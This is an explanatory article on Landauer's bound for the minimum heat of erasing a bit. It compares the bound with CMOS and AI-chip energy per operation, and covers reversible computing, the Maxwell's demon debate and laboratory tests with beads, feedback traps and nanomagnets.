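# The energy floor of digital computing: Landauer's bound and how far chips stand above it

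## What the energy floor is and the terms needed to measure it

Landauer's bound is the least heat that a physical system must release when it erases one bit of information. At room temperature it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, stated it in 1961 in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) recounts that John von Neumann had asked in lectures in 1948 whether a computer at a given temperature must give off heat at all. Landauer's paper gave an answer for machines that discard information.

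Real chips release far more heat than Landauer's bound requires. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), a paper on software for designing low-energy circuits, puts the energy of an ordinary logic gate changing state at about a million times the bound. Chips might therefore have enormous room to improve, unless something other than Landauer's bound stops them much earlier. How much they can improve matters for electricity use. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030.

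### Temperature, kT and entropy

The atoms and electrons in any warm object jostle at random, and temperature measures how hard. Boltzmann's constant k, 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, converts a temperature into an energy, and the product kT is roughly the size of a typical random kick. At 300 kelvin (27 °C, the usual stand-in for room temperature):

kT = 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ × 300 ≈ 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ J

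Thermal kicks much larger than kT are possible but rare. The probability that a part of the system has extra energy E falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), so an extra 10 kT turns up about once in 22,000 observations. A bit held in place by only a few kT will therefore soon flip by itself.

Landauer started from thermal noise. A signal needs roughly kT of energy to stand out from this noise, but it could pass that energy to the next device instead of losing it as heat. Landauer therefore needed entropy to show that some heat is unavoidable.

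Entropy measures how much information is missing from a description of a system. If a fair coin is hidden under a cup, one yes-or-no answer is missing, which is one bit of entropy. If the coin is known to show heads, nothing is missing and the entropy is zero. In general, entropy in bits is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over every possible state, where p is the probability of that state. A coin with a 90% chance of heads has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47 bits of entropy.

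Physicists use the same quantity in different units. For W equally likely states, the entropy is k ln W, so one missing bit (W = 2) equals k ln 2, or 0.693 k. The second law of thermodynamics forbids the total entropy of a closed system to fall. If the entropy of a memory drops, the entropy of its surroundings has to rise by at least as much, normally because heat flows into them, and the least heat for one unknown bit works out at kT ln 2:

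kT ln 2 ≈ 0.693 × 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J

The bound rises in step with temperature. In a chip running at 100 °C it is about 3.6 × 10⁻²¹ J.

### Erasing a bit

Erasing a bit means setting it to a fixed value regardless of what it held before, so that nobody can recover the old value. Landauer's example was a particle that can sit in either of two dips separated by a hump, where the left dip represents 0 and the right dip represents 1. Erasure leaves the particle in the right dip, whichever dip it started in.

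Suppose the operator knows where the particle is. If it is already on the right, the operator does nothing. If it is on the left, the operator pushes it over the hump, then brakes it on the way down and gets the energy back. In principle, neither case uses up any energy. But a computer applies the same push whatever the data, and without friction no single push can bring the particle to rest in the right-hand dip from both starting positions. Landauer proved this by considering the motion in reverse. The same resting state would have to lead to two different histories, which the laws of mechanics do not allow. With friction, a single push can work for both positions, but friction produces heat.

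The minimum of kT ln 2 therefore applies to a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Condon and colleagues point out that erasing a bit already certain to be 0 requires no energy. For a bit with a 90% chance of being 1, the minimum is 0.47 × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ J, though only hardware designed for those odds could reach it.

Most erasure in a computer happens as a by-product of logic. An AND gate takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1:

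| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A two-input AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, but it outputs 0 for three different input pairs. If only the output is kept, a 0 could have come from any of those three. A step is logically irreversible when its inputs cannot always be worked out from what remains after it.

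With random inputs, an AND gate outputs 0 three times in four, and each time log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of information about the inputs are lost. One time in four it outputs 1, and nothing is lost. The average loss is 0.75 × 1.585 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the gate must release at least 1.19 × kT ln 2 ≈ 0.82 kT of heat, or 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ J at room temperature. Landauer analyzed a small three-bit machine built around an AND and printed the result as 1.18 kT, but 1.18 is the loss in bits, which corresponds to 0.82 kT of heat. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, loses exactly one bit. A NOT gate loses none, since its output always reveals its input.

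The inputs of a real AND gate stay on their wires after the output appears, and the information is lost only when the next values overwrite them. Landauer described a three-input device that computes AND and is reversible, because it always leaves enough information to reconstruct its inputs. He doubted that a whole computer built this way would be useful, because it would fill up with leftover data. Condon and colleagues show that a circuit erasing its own copy of a random bit has to release the heat even if a second copy exists elsewhere, as long as the circuit has no access to that copy.

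The other qualification is that "irreversible" has a second meaning in thermodynamics, where it describes a process in which work is lost for good. The two meanings are independent. Erasing a random bit extremely slowly releases kT ln 2 of heat, but an equally slow process that lets the bit become random again can absorb the same amount. Landauer's bound is the minimum heat that erasure must release, and any heat a device releases above it is work lost for good.

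### How a CMOS gate turns charge into heat

Nearly all digital chips use a transistor technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). A CMOS gate contains two groups of transistors that act as switches. One group can connect the gate's output to a power supply at a fixed voltage V, and the other can connect it to ground. When the inputs are steady, only one group conducts. The output wire and the transistors it feeds have a small capacitance C, so they hold a charge of C × V when their voltage is V. A charged output represents 1 and an uncharged output represents 0.

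While the output stays put, almost no current flows, apart from leakage through transistors that are meant to be off. The cost comes when the output changes. *Power, Energy, and Energy-Delay*, a section of a 2002 textbook chapter on the simplest CMOS gate, the inverter, derives it in a few lines:

1. To raise the output from 0 to 1, the supply delivers a charge CV at the fixed voltage V. That takes an energy of CV².
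2. The voltage on the capacitance starts at zero and climbs to V, so the charge arrives, on average, at half the full voltage. The capacitance ends up storing ½CV².
3. The other ½CV² has become heat in the transistors on the way.
4. When the output later returns to 0, the second group of transistors connects it to ground, and the stored ½CV² becomes heat there.

Each change of state therefore dissipates ½CV², and a full cycle of charging and discharging dissipates CV². Lowering the transistor's resistance does not reduce this heat, because the current is larger but flows for a shorter time. Energy is lost because the supply is at full voltage while the output is still at zero, so the charge falls through a large voltage difference. Raising the supply voltage gradually along with the output avoids most of this loss, which is the idea behind adiabatic switching.

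The textbook's inverter has a capacitance of 6 femtofarads (6 × 10⁻¹⁵ farads) and a supply of 2.5 volts:

½CV² = 0.5 × 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 2.5² ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ J

This is about 6.5 million times Landauer's bound. The energy lost scales with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage has greatly reduced the loss. At 0.7 volts, about what chips use now, the same capacitance would lose 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ J, about 13 times less.

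The heat a present-day chip produces depends on how much charge it moves and at what voltage, and hardly at all on how many bits it erases. An inverter, for example, performs NOT, which loses no information, but it still dissipates ½CV² every time its output changes.

### Units and number formats

Energies in this field span about nine orders of magnitude, so each unit is a thousand times the one before it. The table's figures for the memory and the gate come from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They describe typical hardware, and the energies vary a good deal between chips.

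| Unit | Joules | Multiple of Landauer's bound at 300 K | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| picojoule (pJ) | 10⁻¹² | 350 million | Reading one bit from main memory: about 5 pJ |
| femtojoule (fJ) | 10⁻¹⁵ | 350,000 | The textbook inverter, one round trip: 37.5 fJ |
| attojoule (aJ) | 10⁻¹⁸ | 350 | Switching one of the most frugal CMOS gates: about 100 aJ |
| zeptojoule (zJ) | 10⁻²¹ | 0.35 | Erasing one unknown bit: 2.87 zJ |

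AI chips mostly multiply and add numbers. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one such operation on numbers with fractional parts. FLOPS, with a final S, usually means floating-point operations per second. A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's power by its operations per second gives the joules per FLOP. Some authors quote the inverse, FLOP per joule.

The energy also depends on how many bits each number has. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a few significant digits. FP16 stores a number in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 patterns. FP4 uses 4 bits, which allows only 16. That is too coarse for most science but often good enough for running neural networks, and increasingly for training them.

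Arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less energy mainly because of how multiplication works. A simple multiplier combines each bit of one number with each bit of the other, so it needs 16 AND gates for 4-bit numbers and 256 for 16-bit numbers. Ho and colleagues therefore treat one FP16 operation as equivalent to 16 FP4 operations. Actual chips fall short of that ratio. NVIDIA lists its Rubin processor at 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in its own 4-bit format for training and 4 × 10¹⁵ in FP16, a ratio of just under nine. A figure for energy per FLOP is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number format.

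### Three different levels

Discussions of this subject often run together three levels of energy.

The lowest energy floor is the absolute one, kT ln 2 for each unknown bit erased. It applies to every technology that erases bits, and a better transistor cannot lower it. The floor for a whole operation depends on how many bits are lost. If a chip multiplies two random FP16 numbers and keeps only the 16-bit result, 32 bits go in and at most 16 remain. At least 16 bits are lost, so the floor is 16 × 2.87 ≈ 46 zJ. Keeping the inputs lowers this floor, and a computer that erased nothing would not be subject to it.

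Far above it lies the practical floor, the lowest energy per operation that conventional CMOS could reach once reliability, wires and voltage limits are counted. Ho and colleagues estimate it at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, which is 0.21 fJ each, or by their factor of 16 about 3.4 fJ for FP16. The estimate is rough, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five in either direction, and it assumes that chips go on dumping their charge to ground. (They also quote Landauer's bound at 300 K as 4 × 10⁻²¹ J, which is really kT. The slip is tiny beside their other uncertainties.)

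By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin processors can perform 160 × 10¹⁸ FP16 operations per second at peak speed, which is about 0.6 pJ per operation.

By these numbers, an FP16 multiplication on present hardware uses about 14 million times the energy of the absolute floor, but only about 180 times that of the practical one. Conventional CMOS will probably stop improving near the practical floor, which is about 75,000 times higher than the absolute floor. Dividing 0.6 pJ by 2.87 zJ gives a ratio of more than 200 million, but this overstates the gap because it compares the energy of a whole multiplication with the floor for a single bit.

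## Working out the minimum energy for erasing a bit

Landauer derived kT ln 2 by counting entropy, and he warned that his reasoning did not guarantee that anyone could reach this minimum. In the ideal case, a slow procedure does reach it, and tracking the energy through that procedure gives a second derivation of the same value.

### Lower the hump, tilt, raise the hump

Landauer's particle sits in one of two dips, left for 0 and right for 1, and its warm surroundings kick it at random. It is equally likely to start in either dip. Erasing the bit here means resetting it to 0. Landauer reset his to 1, but the calculation is the same.

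1. Lower the hump until thermal kicks carry the particle across it easily. The particle now wanders between the two dips.
2. Slowly raise the right-hand dip. The particle spends less and less time there.
3. When the right-hand dip is so high that the particle is almost never in it, raise the hump again.
4. Bring the right-hand dip back down to its old height. The particle is on the left, so this does nothing to it.

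These steps are the same whatever the bit held before. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, described a version for a tiny magnet in *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (1982). The magnet's two directions of magnetization correspond to the two dips. The operator slides the magnet into a sideways magnetic field, where its magnetization no longer favors either direction, rotates it slightly so that one direction is favored, slides it out and rotates it back.

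Only the second step costs work. Lifting a dip takes energy when the particle is in it and none when the dip is empty. Once the right-hand dip stands an energy Δ above the left one, the chance of finding the particle there is 1/(1 + e^(Δ/kT)). Lifting the dip by a further small amount dΔ therefore costs, on average, that chance times dΔ. Adding up the whole climb gives:

W = ∫ dΔ / (1 + e^(Δ/kT)), from Δ = 0 to ∞, = kT ln 2 ≈ 0.693 kT

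A calculator is enough to check this. If the dip rises in sudden jumps of kT and the particle settles after each one, the successive jumps take 0.5, 0.269, 0.119, 0.047 kT and so on, about 0.96 kT in all. With jumps a tenth of that size the total is 0.72 kT, and smaller jumps bring it arbitrarily close to 0.693 kT.

The dips end at the heights they started from, so the particle has the same average energy as before. All the work has gone into the surroundings as heat.

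The entropy argument gives the same figure. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so making up for the memory's loss of k ln 2, or 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, takes at least kT ln 2. At 300 K that is the familiar 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J. At 350 K it is:

9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ × 350 ≈ 3.35 × 10⁻²¹ J

At 350 K (77 °C), an ordinary temperature for a busy chip, the bound is a sixth higher than at 300 K. The entropy argument applies to every possible erasure procedure, while the tilting calculation applies to only one.

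### Bits that are not random, and erasures that fail

Erasing memory releases heat of at least T times the fall in the memory's entropy. *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* (DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, 2016) gives this minimum as kT ln 2 × (H before − H after), where H is the memory's entropy in bits. The table applies the rule to four erasures at 300 K.

| Erasure | Entropy before | Entropy after | Minimum heat |
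|---|---|---|---|
| Random bit, set to 0 | 0.693 k | 0 | 0.693 kT (2.87 zJ) |
| Bit already 90% likely to be 0, set to 0 | 0.325 k | 0 | 0.325 kT (1.35 zJ) |
| Random bit, erasure fails 10% of the time | 0.693 k | 0.325 k | 0.368 kT (1.52 zJ) |
| One of two identical random bits, the other still available | 0.693 k | 0.693 k | 0 |

The 0.325 k is the 0.47 bits of entropy in a 90–10 coin, converted at 0.693 k per bit.

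To reach the minimum for the bit that is 90% likely to be 0, the operator has to use the odds. Before lowering the hump, the operator raises the right-hand dip by kT ln 9, about 2.2 kT. The particle is in that dip one time in ten, so this takes 0.22 kT of work on average. At that height, a particle free to move between the dips would spend exactly 10% of its time on the right, so lowering the hump doesn't change the odds. Raising the dip the rest of the way takes another 0.105 kT, for a total of 0.325 kT. An operator who ignores the odds and runs the ordinary routine does the full 0.693 kT of work.

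An erasure that fails 10% of the time raises the dip only to the same 2.2 kT. This takes 0.588 kT of work, and lowering the dip returns 0.22 kT because the particle is still in it one time in ten, so the net work is 0.368 kT. *Designing Memory Bits with Dissipation lower than the Landauer's Bound* (Talukdar, Bhaban and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula for any success rate p as kT × (ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)). A 10% error rate reduces the heat by almost half, but no ordinary computer could work with such a memory. At one failure in a million, the reduction is only about 0.000015 kT.

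The same paper analyzes dips of unequal width. If the dip for 0 is twice as wide as the dip for 1, the particle has more room at the end, and the minimum for erasing a random bit falls to 0.35 kT. The saving disappears when the computer next writes a random bit into that memory. Half the time the particle must move from the wide dip into the narrow one, which costs kT ln 2, or 0.35 kT on average.

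Two bits that hold the same random value have one bit of entropy in total. Clearing one of them leaves that entropy in the other, so none has to go into the surroundings. The operator uses the original to tilt the copy's dips toward the value the copy already holds, and only then lowers the hump. The particle does not spread into the other dip, so the heat can be made as small as desired by working slowly enough. In Bennett's example of seven identical tapes of random data, subtracting one tape from the others blanks six of them with no minimum heat, but the seventh can't be cleared this way because no copy of it remains.

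The bound can be much lower when some cases are far more likely than others. DeBenedictis and colleagues calculated it for a memory cell modeled on a synapse. The cell is told to store a value in one step out of 100, and in 99% of those steps it already holds that value. It must release at least about 0.0006 kT of heat per step, roughly a thousandth of kT ln 2.

### Reading, copying and moving a bit

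The minimum energy for copying a random bit onto a blank one is zero, because the total entropy stays at one bit. The original holds that entropy before the copy, and the two bits share it afterward. The minimum for reading a bit is also zero, since reading means copying the bit into the reader's memory. Moving a bit amounts to copying it and then clearing the original against the copy, and the minimum for that is zero too. Copying onto a bit that holds an old random value takes at least kT ln 2, because destroying the old value reduces the total entropy from two bits to one.

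Physicists took some time to accept this. Bennett recounts that von Neumann, in a 1949 lecture, said that every elementary act of information, including sending it, dissipates at least kT ln 2. Léon Brillouin reached a similar view by working out how light would detect the holes in a punched tape. Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, blamed casual blackboard reasoning that treated the kT a signal needs as energy it must lose.

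Living cells copy information using little energy. An enzyme called RNA polymerase moves along a strand of DNA and builds a matching strand of RNA. Bennett argued that under the right chemical conditions it could use less than kT per letter, although a cell copying quickly uses about 20 kT.

### Moving entropy and creating it

Suppose the operator runs the four-step routine on a bit that is certain to be 0. The particle starts on the left. Lowering the hump lets it spread into both dips, like gas leaking into an empty chamber. A suitable device could have drawn kT ln 2 of work from that spreading, but the routine doesn't include one. The tilt then does kT ln 2 of work to squeeze the particle back to the left. The surroundings have gained 2.87 zJ of heat, although the memory is unchanged.

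With a random bit, the particle is already equally likely to be on either side, so lowering the hump does not change those odds. The surroundings gain the entropy that the memory loses, so the total stays the same.

| Bit put through the slow routine | Memory's entropy | Surroundings' entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | falls by k ln 2 | rises by k ln 2 | no change |
| Already known | no change | rises by k ln 2 | rises by k ln 2 |

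The heat is the same in both rows, but the operator can recover it only in the first, by running the steps slowly in reverse, which leaves the bit random again. Blank memory can therefore be used to do work. Bennett calculated that N blank bits can supply N × kT ln 2 of work as they become random.

Most of the bits in a computer look random but follow from the program and its inputs. Bennett's example is a tape that holds the binary digits of pi. The digits look like random coin tosses, and erasing a million of them one at a time releases at least 2.87 × 10⁻¹⁵ J. But a computer can calculate pi, so in principle it can also run that calculation backward and return the tape to blanks while releasing almost no heat, which it could not do with a million real coin tosses.

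If two FP16 numbers are still in memory after being multiplied, they completely determine their product. A chip that overwrites the 16-bit product without using them still releases at least 46 zJ of heat, all of it avoidable.

The philosopher Orly Shenker drew a different conclusion from the same fact. She argued that the bound does not apply, because a computer that follows fixed rules passes through one definite chain of states, so two paths never actually merge. Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, replied that a routine able to merge two paths wastes kT ln 2 even when only one of them was possible, as the known bit shows. He argued that the fixed chain of states does, however, allow the program to be rewritten so that it never merges paths.

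### Any computation can run without erasure

Landauer had expected a computer that never erased anything to fill up with leftover data. In 1973, Bennett showed in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* how such a computer could clear that data without erasing it.

A small example needs only one kind of gate. The gate takes three bits, leaves the first two alone, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Using it twice in a row puts everything back. Suppose the task is to find whether a, b and c are all 1, with two blank bits t and r to work with:

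1. Apply the gate to a, b and t. Now t holds "a AND b".
2. Apply it to t, c and r. Now r holds the answer.
3. Apply it to a, b and t again. This returns t to 0.

The computer ends with its inputs, the answer and a blank workspace, without having erased anything. An ordinary chip would have left t in memory and later erased it by overwriting it.

Bennett proved the general case for Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape and can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. His machine first runs the program while recording on a second tape which rule it used at each step. It copies the answer onto a third, blank tape, then runs the program backward, using the record to undo each step and blanking the record as it goes.

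If the original program takes n steps and its answer is m symbols long, the reversible machine takes 4n + 4m + 5 steps. For a million-step program with a 100-symbol answer, that is 4,000,405 steps. The factor of four arises because the machine splits each original step in two and runs them all forward and then backward.

The record is the bigger problem, since a million steps need a million entries. Bennett shortened it by splitting the job into segments and clearing the record after each one. The machine saves a snapshot of its working memory after every segment and clears the snapshots the same way when the job is done. If the program uses 100 squares of working memory, 100 segments of 10,000 steps need 10,000 squares for the record and 10,000 for the snapshots, a total of 20,000 instead of a million. The running time roughly doubles.

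The machine has to keep its input, because many inputs can lead to the same answer. Bennett found a longer, seven-stage procedure that clears the input too, but it works only when the answer determines the input. A later section covers how close real reversible circuits come to this ideal.

### Maxwell's demon

Bennett also used erasure to answer an old puzzle about the second law. In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that controls a door between two chambers of gas. By letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, the being makes one side hot and the other cold without doing any work, which the second law forbids.

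In 1929 Leó Szilárd reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box. The demon slides a partition into the middle and checks which half holds the molecule. It puts a piston on the empty side and lets the molecule push the piston back to the end of the box. If the expansion is slow, the molecule does kT ln 2 of work, using energy drawn as heat from the surroundings. The demon then removes the piston and starts again. Each round seems to turn 2.87 zJ of heat into work at a single temperature.

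Szilárd argued that entropy must rise somewhere in the cycle. Most readers took him to mean that it rises when the demon looks, and Brillouin tried to prove this from the energy of the light the demon would need. In his 1982 review, Bennett attributed the rise to erasing the demon's memory instead. Looking copies the molecule's position into memory, and if the memory is blank, this need not use any energy. But at the end of the round the memory still holds "left" or "right", and the demon can't work out which from the state of the box. To begin the next round with a blank memory, the demon must erase a random bit. This takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which is exactly what the round gained.

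A demon with one gigabyte of blank memory, or 8 billion bits, could extract about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ J of work before it had to use energy to erase bits.

### Earman and Norton's objections

John Earman and John Norton rejected this solution in *Exorcist XIV* (1999) by posing a dilemma. If the demon is a physical system that obeys the second law, the law already implies that it will fail, and talk of information adds nothing. If the demon does not obey the second law, a minimum energy for erasure derived from that law cannot stop it.

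Bennett conceded in 2003 that they had made this point "with some justice". He also accepted that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but he still found it useful because it corrects the belief that measuring or copying must use energy.

Earman and Norton proposed a counterexample to Landauer's bound, a demon that runs one program when its memory reads "left" and another when it reads "right". Each program is written for a known memory state, so it can reset the memory without dissipating energy. Bennett rejected the counterexample because both programs end by jumping back to the same first instruction. He argued that this jump merges two possible histories into one, so the demon loses a bit just as it would by erasing its memory.

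Norton (2005), in *Eaters of the lotus*, then attacked the derivation itself. He argued that the entropy comes from lowering the hump, which lets the particle spread, and that nobody had shown this step to be necessary. The dispute is about what "entropy" means for a memory that holds a definite value nobody knows. Bennett counts the missing knowledge as entropy. Norton does not, so on his accounting the spreading creates k ln 2 of entropy every time. He debated this with the physicists Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan in an exchange of letters, *Some Like It Hot*. Both accountings give the same heat for the four-step routine but differ on whether some other routine could release less.

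In 2007, the philosopher James Ladyman and three co-authors offered a proof that no routine can erase random bits for less than 0.693 kT each. Suppose a device did it for 0.5 kT. If it were used to clear the demon's memory in Szilárd's box, which yields 0.693 kT of work per round, each round would turn 0.193 kT of heat into work with no other change, which breaks the second law. Their proof assumes that the law holds on average and that a single molecule can expand reversibly. Norton denied the second assumption, and Ladyman and Robertson replied to him in *Landauer Defended* (2013).

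Norton's reason was that a molecular process running infinitely slowly is in equilibrium at every stage, so thermal fluctuations move it backward as readily as forward and it never reliably finishes. In *No-Go Result for the Thermodynamics of Computation*, Norton (2010) calculated that odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the final stage require dissipating about kT ln 20, or 3 kT, of energy. That is more than four times kT ln 2, and it applies whether or not the step erases anything. He extended the argument in 2013 in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*.

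If Norton is right, erasing a bit takes more than kT ln 2 of energy, so the bound still holds as a minimum. But his result casts doubt on the related claim that every step except erasure can use almost no energy, which is the basis of reversible computing.

Bennett's 1973 paper describes a computer that random kicks push back and forth along its chain of steps, with a small energy loss ε per step to make it drift forward. Individual steps need not finish reliably, as long as the computer stays at the end once it gets there. A single extra loss of kT ln(3kT/ε) at the last step gives it a 95% chance of being there. With ε at 0.01 kT, a million steps dissipate 10,000 kT, plus 5.7 kT at the last step, whereas Norton's minimum of 3 kT per step would add up to 3 million kT. The drawback is that such a computer advances at about a hundredth of its maximum rate. Norton's minimum does apply to any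 step that has to finish reliably by itself, as every step in today's chips does.

### The claim that survives

In stochastic thermodynamics, which studies systems small enough for random kicks to matter, the heat varies from one erasure to the next, and the bound applies to the average. Suppose an operator lowers the hump and raises the right-hand dip by 5 kT in a single jump. The jump takes no energy if the dip is empty and 5 kT if it is occupied, and each happens half the time. Some erasures therefore use less than kT ln 2, but the average is 2.5 kT.

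A result that Christopher Jarzynski proved in 1997 shows that completely erasing a random bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work on average, however fast or inefficient the procedure. The average of e^(−W/kT) over many runs, where W is the work done in each run, is exactly ½, which is possible only if the average of W is at least kT ln 2. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold, in *Shakin' All Over* (2020), also proved Landauer's principle from statistical mechanics, without ignoring fluctuations or assuming that any process is reversible.

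A proof along these lines assumes only that the memory and its surroundings together obey ordinary mechanics, and that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium with no connection to the data. Mechanics keeps the total entropy constant when every detail is tracked, so entropy that leaves the memory must go into the surroundings. Equilibrium is the state with the most entropy for a given energy, so the surroundings can gain entropy only by absorbing heat, at least T times the entropy gained.

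The assumption of equilibrium largely takes the place of the second law in this derivation. Earman and Norton are therefore right that Landauer's principle is a poor independent argument for that law. The bound still applies to chips, since nobody expects a processor to break the second law.

On average, erasing information into surroundings at temperature T releases heat of at least T times the entropy the memory loses. That entropy is smaller when 0 and 1 are not equally likely, or when the eraser can use a copy of the data. A designer could move the entropy into a supply of blank memory instead of releasing heat, but would eventually have to erase that memory too. How close a whole machine can come to using no energy by avoiding erasure depends on the energy its controls use, which the bound does not cover.

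## Checking the minimum against laboratory experiments

Nobody tested Landauer's bound for half a century after 1961, mainly because the heat is too small to measure with a thermometer. If all 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J stayed inside a glass bead two thousandths of a millimeter across, the bead would warm by about half a billionth of a degree. Since 2012 several groups have tested the bound by calculating the heat from camera or laser measurements.

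### Heat from a particle's path

The physicist Ken Sekimoto published the main method for measuring the heat in 1997. A tiny particle in water stops almost immediately when nothing pushes it, so the work that forces do on it turns into heat in the water almost at once. Work is force times distance, so an experimenter who films the particle and knows the force at each position can calculate the heat by multiplying each small step by the force and adding up the results.

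In one run of the first test, a push that rose steadily to 1.89 × 10⁻¹⁴ newtons moved a bead between two dips 0.9 micrometers apart. The dips were about equally deep, so only the push counts. If the bead crossed when the push had reached a third of its peak, the heat was:

6.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 1.4 kT

A bead that started in the correct dip would barely move and would release little heat, so the average over both starting positions would be about 0.7 kT. The camera located the bead to within 10 nanometers, and at this force such an error changes the heat by only about 2% of the bound.

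Researchers work out the shape of the dips from the same kind of film. A particle at temperature T spends time at each position in proportion to e^(−U/kT), where U is its potential energy there, so they can calculate U from a long record of its positions. The method assumes this standard theory of random motion. It leaves out the energy used by the laser, camera and computer, because the bound applies only to the memory and its surroundings.

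### Beads in water

Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, ran the first test at room temperature. They trapped a silica bead in water with a laser that switched between two points 10,000 times a second, creating two energy wells. At a laser power of 48 milliwatts, the energy barrier between the wells exceeded 8 kT, and the bead would cross it unaided only about once every 3,000 seconds.

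To erase the bit, the team lowered the laser power to 15 milliwatts over one second, which reduced the hump to 2.2 kT. They then moved the water past the bead faster and faster, so that the drag pushed the bead toward the chosen dip. They stopped the flow and took another second to restore the hump. They typically averaged the heat over more than 600 cycles.

The average heat fell as the push got slower, and it leveled off near kT ln 2. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, fitted it with a simple rule, where τ is the duration of the push in seconds:

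heat ≈ kT × (0.693 + 8.15/τ)

A 5-second push therefore releases about 2.3 kT and a 40-second push about 0.9 kT. When the team treated the limit for very slow erasures as a free parameter in the fit, they got 0.72 kT, compared with the expected 0.693 kT. The error on each measured point was about ±0.15 kT.

One weakness of the test was that the bead ended in the correct dip at most about 95% of the time, because it could hop back while the hump was still rising. Bérut and colleagues averaged only the successful runs to estimate the heat of a perfect erasure. This choice greatly affects the result when the push is weak. At an 80% success rate, the successful runs averaged 0.59 kT, but all runs together averaged 0.26 kT, which is still above the minimum of 0.19 kT for that success rate. The team also left out the heat from lowering and raising the hump, which they estimated from simulations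 to be about 10% of the bound.

The same data allow a check that works at any erasure speed. Jarzynski's result implies that the average of e^(−W/kT) is ½ for a complete erasure, so its negative natural logarithm should be 0.693. The measured value was close to that for every duration except the shortest, 5 seconds. With a 10-second push, the average heat was about 1.5 kT, but this calculation still gave about kT ln 2.

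Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, solved the problem of failed erasures by using a computer to simulate the dips. A camera photographed a fluorescent particle, 200 nanometers across, every 10 milliseconds. The computer calculated the force a pair of dips would exert at the particle's position, and electrodes applied it. This let the team set the hump between the dips at 13 kT, high enough that the wait for a spontaneous hop would be about 100 times longer than their longest erasure.

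The dips were 5 micrometers apart, and the particle needed about 15 seconds to drift that far. The team collected an hour of data for each erasure time, then extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure. The result was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

They also ran a control, lowering and raising the hump in the same way but never tilting the dips. The particle ended up on either side at random, so it had two possible positions both before and after, and no information was lost. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT of work. Subtracting that from the work of full erasure leaves 0.66 ± 0.04 kT for the step that turns two possible positions into one.

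Single runs often fell below kT ln 2 in both experiments, and in some of them the particle even absorbed heat from the water.

Both teams used the routine of lowering the hump, tilting, and raising the hump again. Their results show that the heat this routine releases approaches kT ln 2 but does not fall below it, however slowly the routine is run. The claim that no other routine could release less heat, which Norton disputes, rests on theory rather than on these experiments.

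### Magnets, molecules and a single ion

*Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, Lambson and colleagues, 2016) describes a test on magnets like those in Bennett's example. Each magnet was less than 100 nanometers across and 10 nanometers thick, and stored a bit in the direction of its magnetization. One magnetic field removed the energy barrier between the two directions, and a second field selected one of them.

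The experimenters calculated the heat from a graph of magnetization against field. A magnet's response lags behind a field that rises and falls, so the rising and falling curves enclose a loop whose area is an energy. The two fields trace their loops in opposite directions, and the difference between the areas is the heat of the erasure. The experimenters measured the magnetization of about 10,000 magnets at once by reflecting a laser off the sample, and each full sweep of the field took 20 minutes.

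Five runs at 300 K gave an average of 6.09 ± 1.43 zJ per magnet, about twice the bound. A set of runs between 300 and 400 K averaged 4.2 ± 0.9 zJ. Hong and colleagues describe their result as within two standard deviations of the bound, which is right for the 4.2 zJ average, but the 300 K average is about 2.2 standard deviations above it. They attribute most of the excess to magnets misaligned with the fields by about a degree. The bound should rise by a third between 300 and 400 K, but the runs varied too much to show this. The experiment is much less precise than the feedback trap, though its memory is far closer to real magnetic storage.

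Neri and López-Suárez (*Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, 2016) reset a micromechanical bit and measured heat close to the limit. They operated the device at an effective temperature, so they compared the heat with kT ln 2 at that temperature rather than at room temperature.

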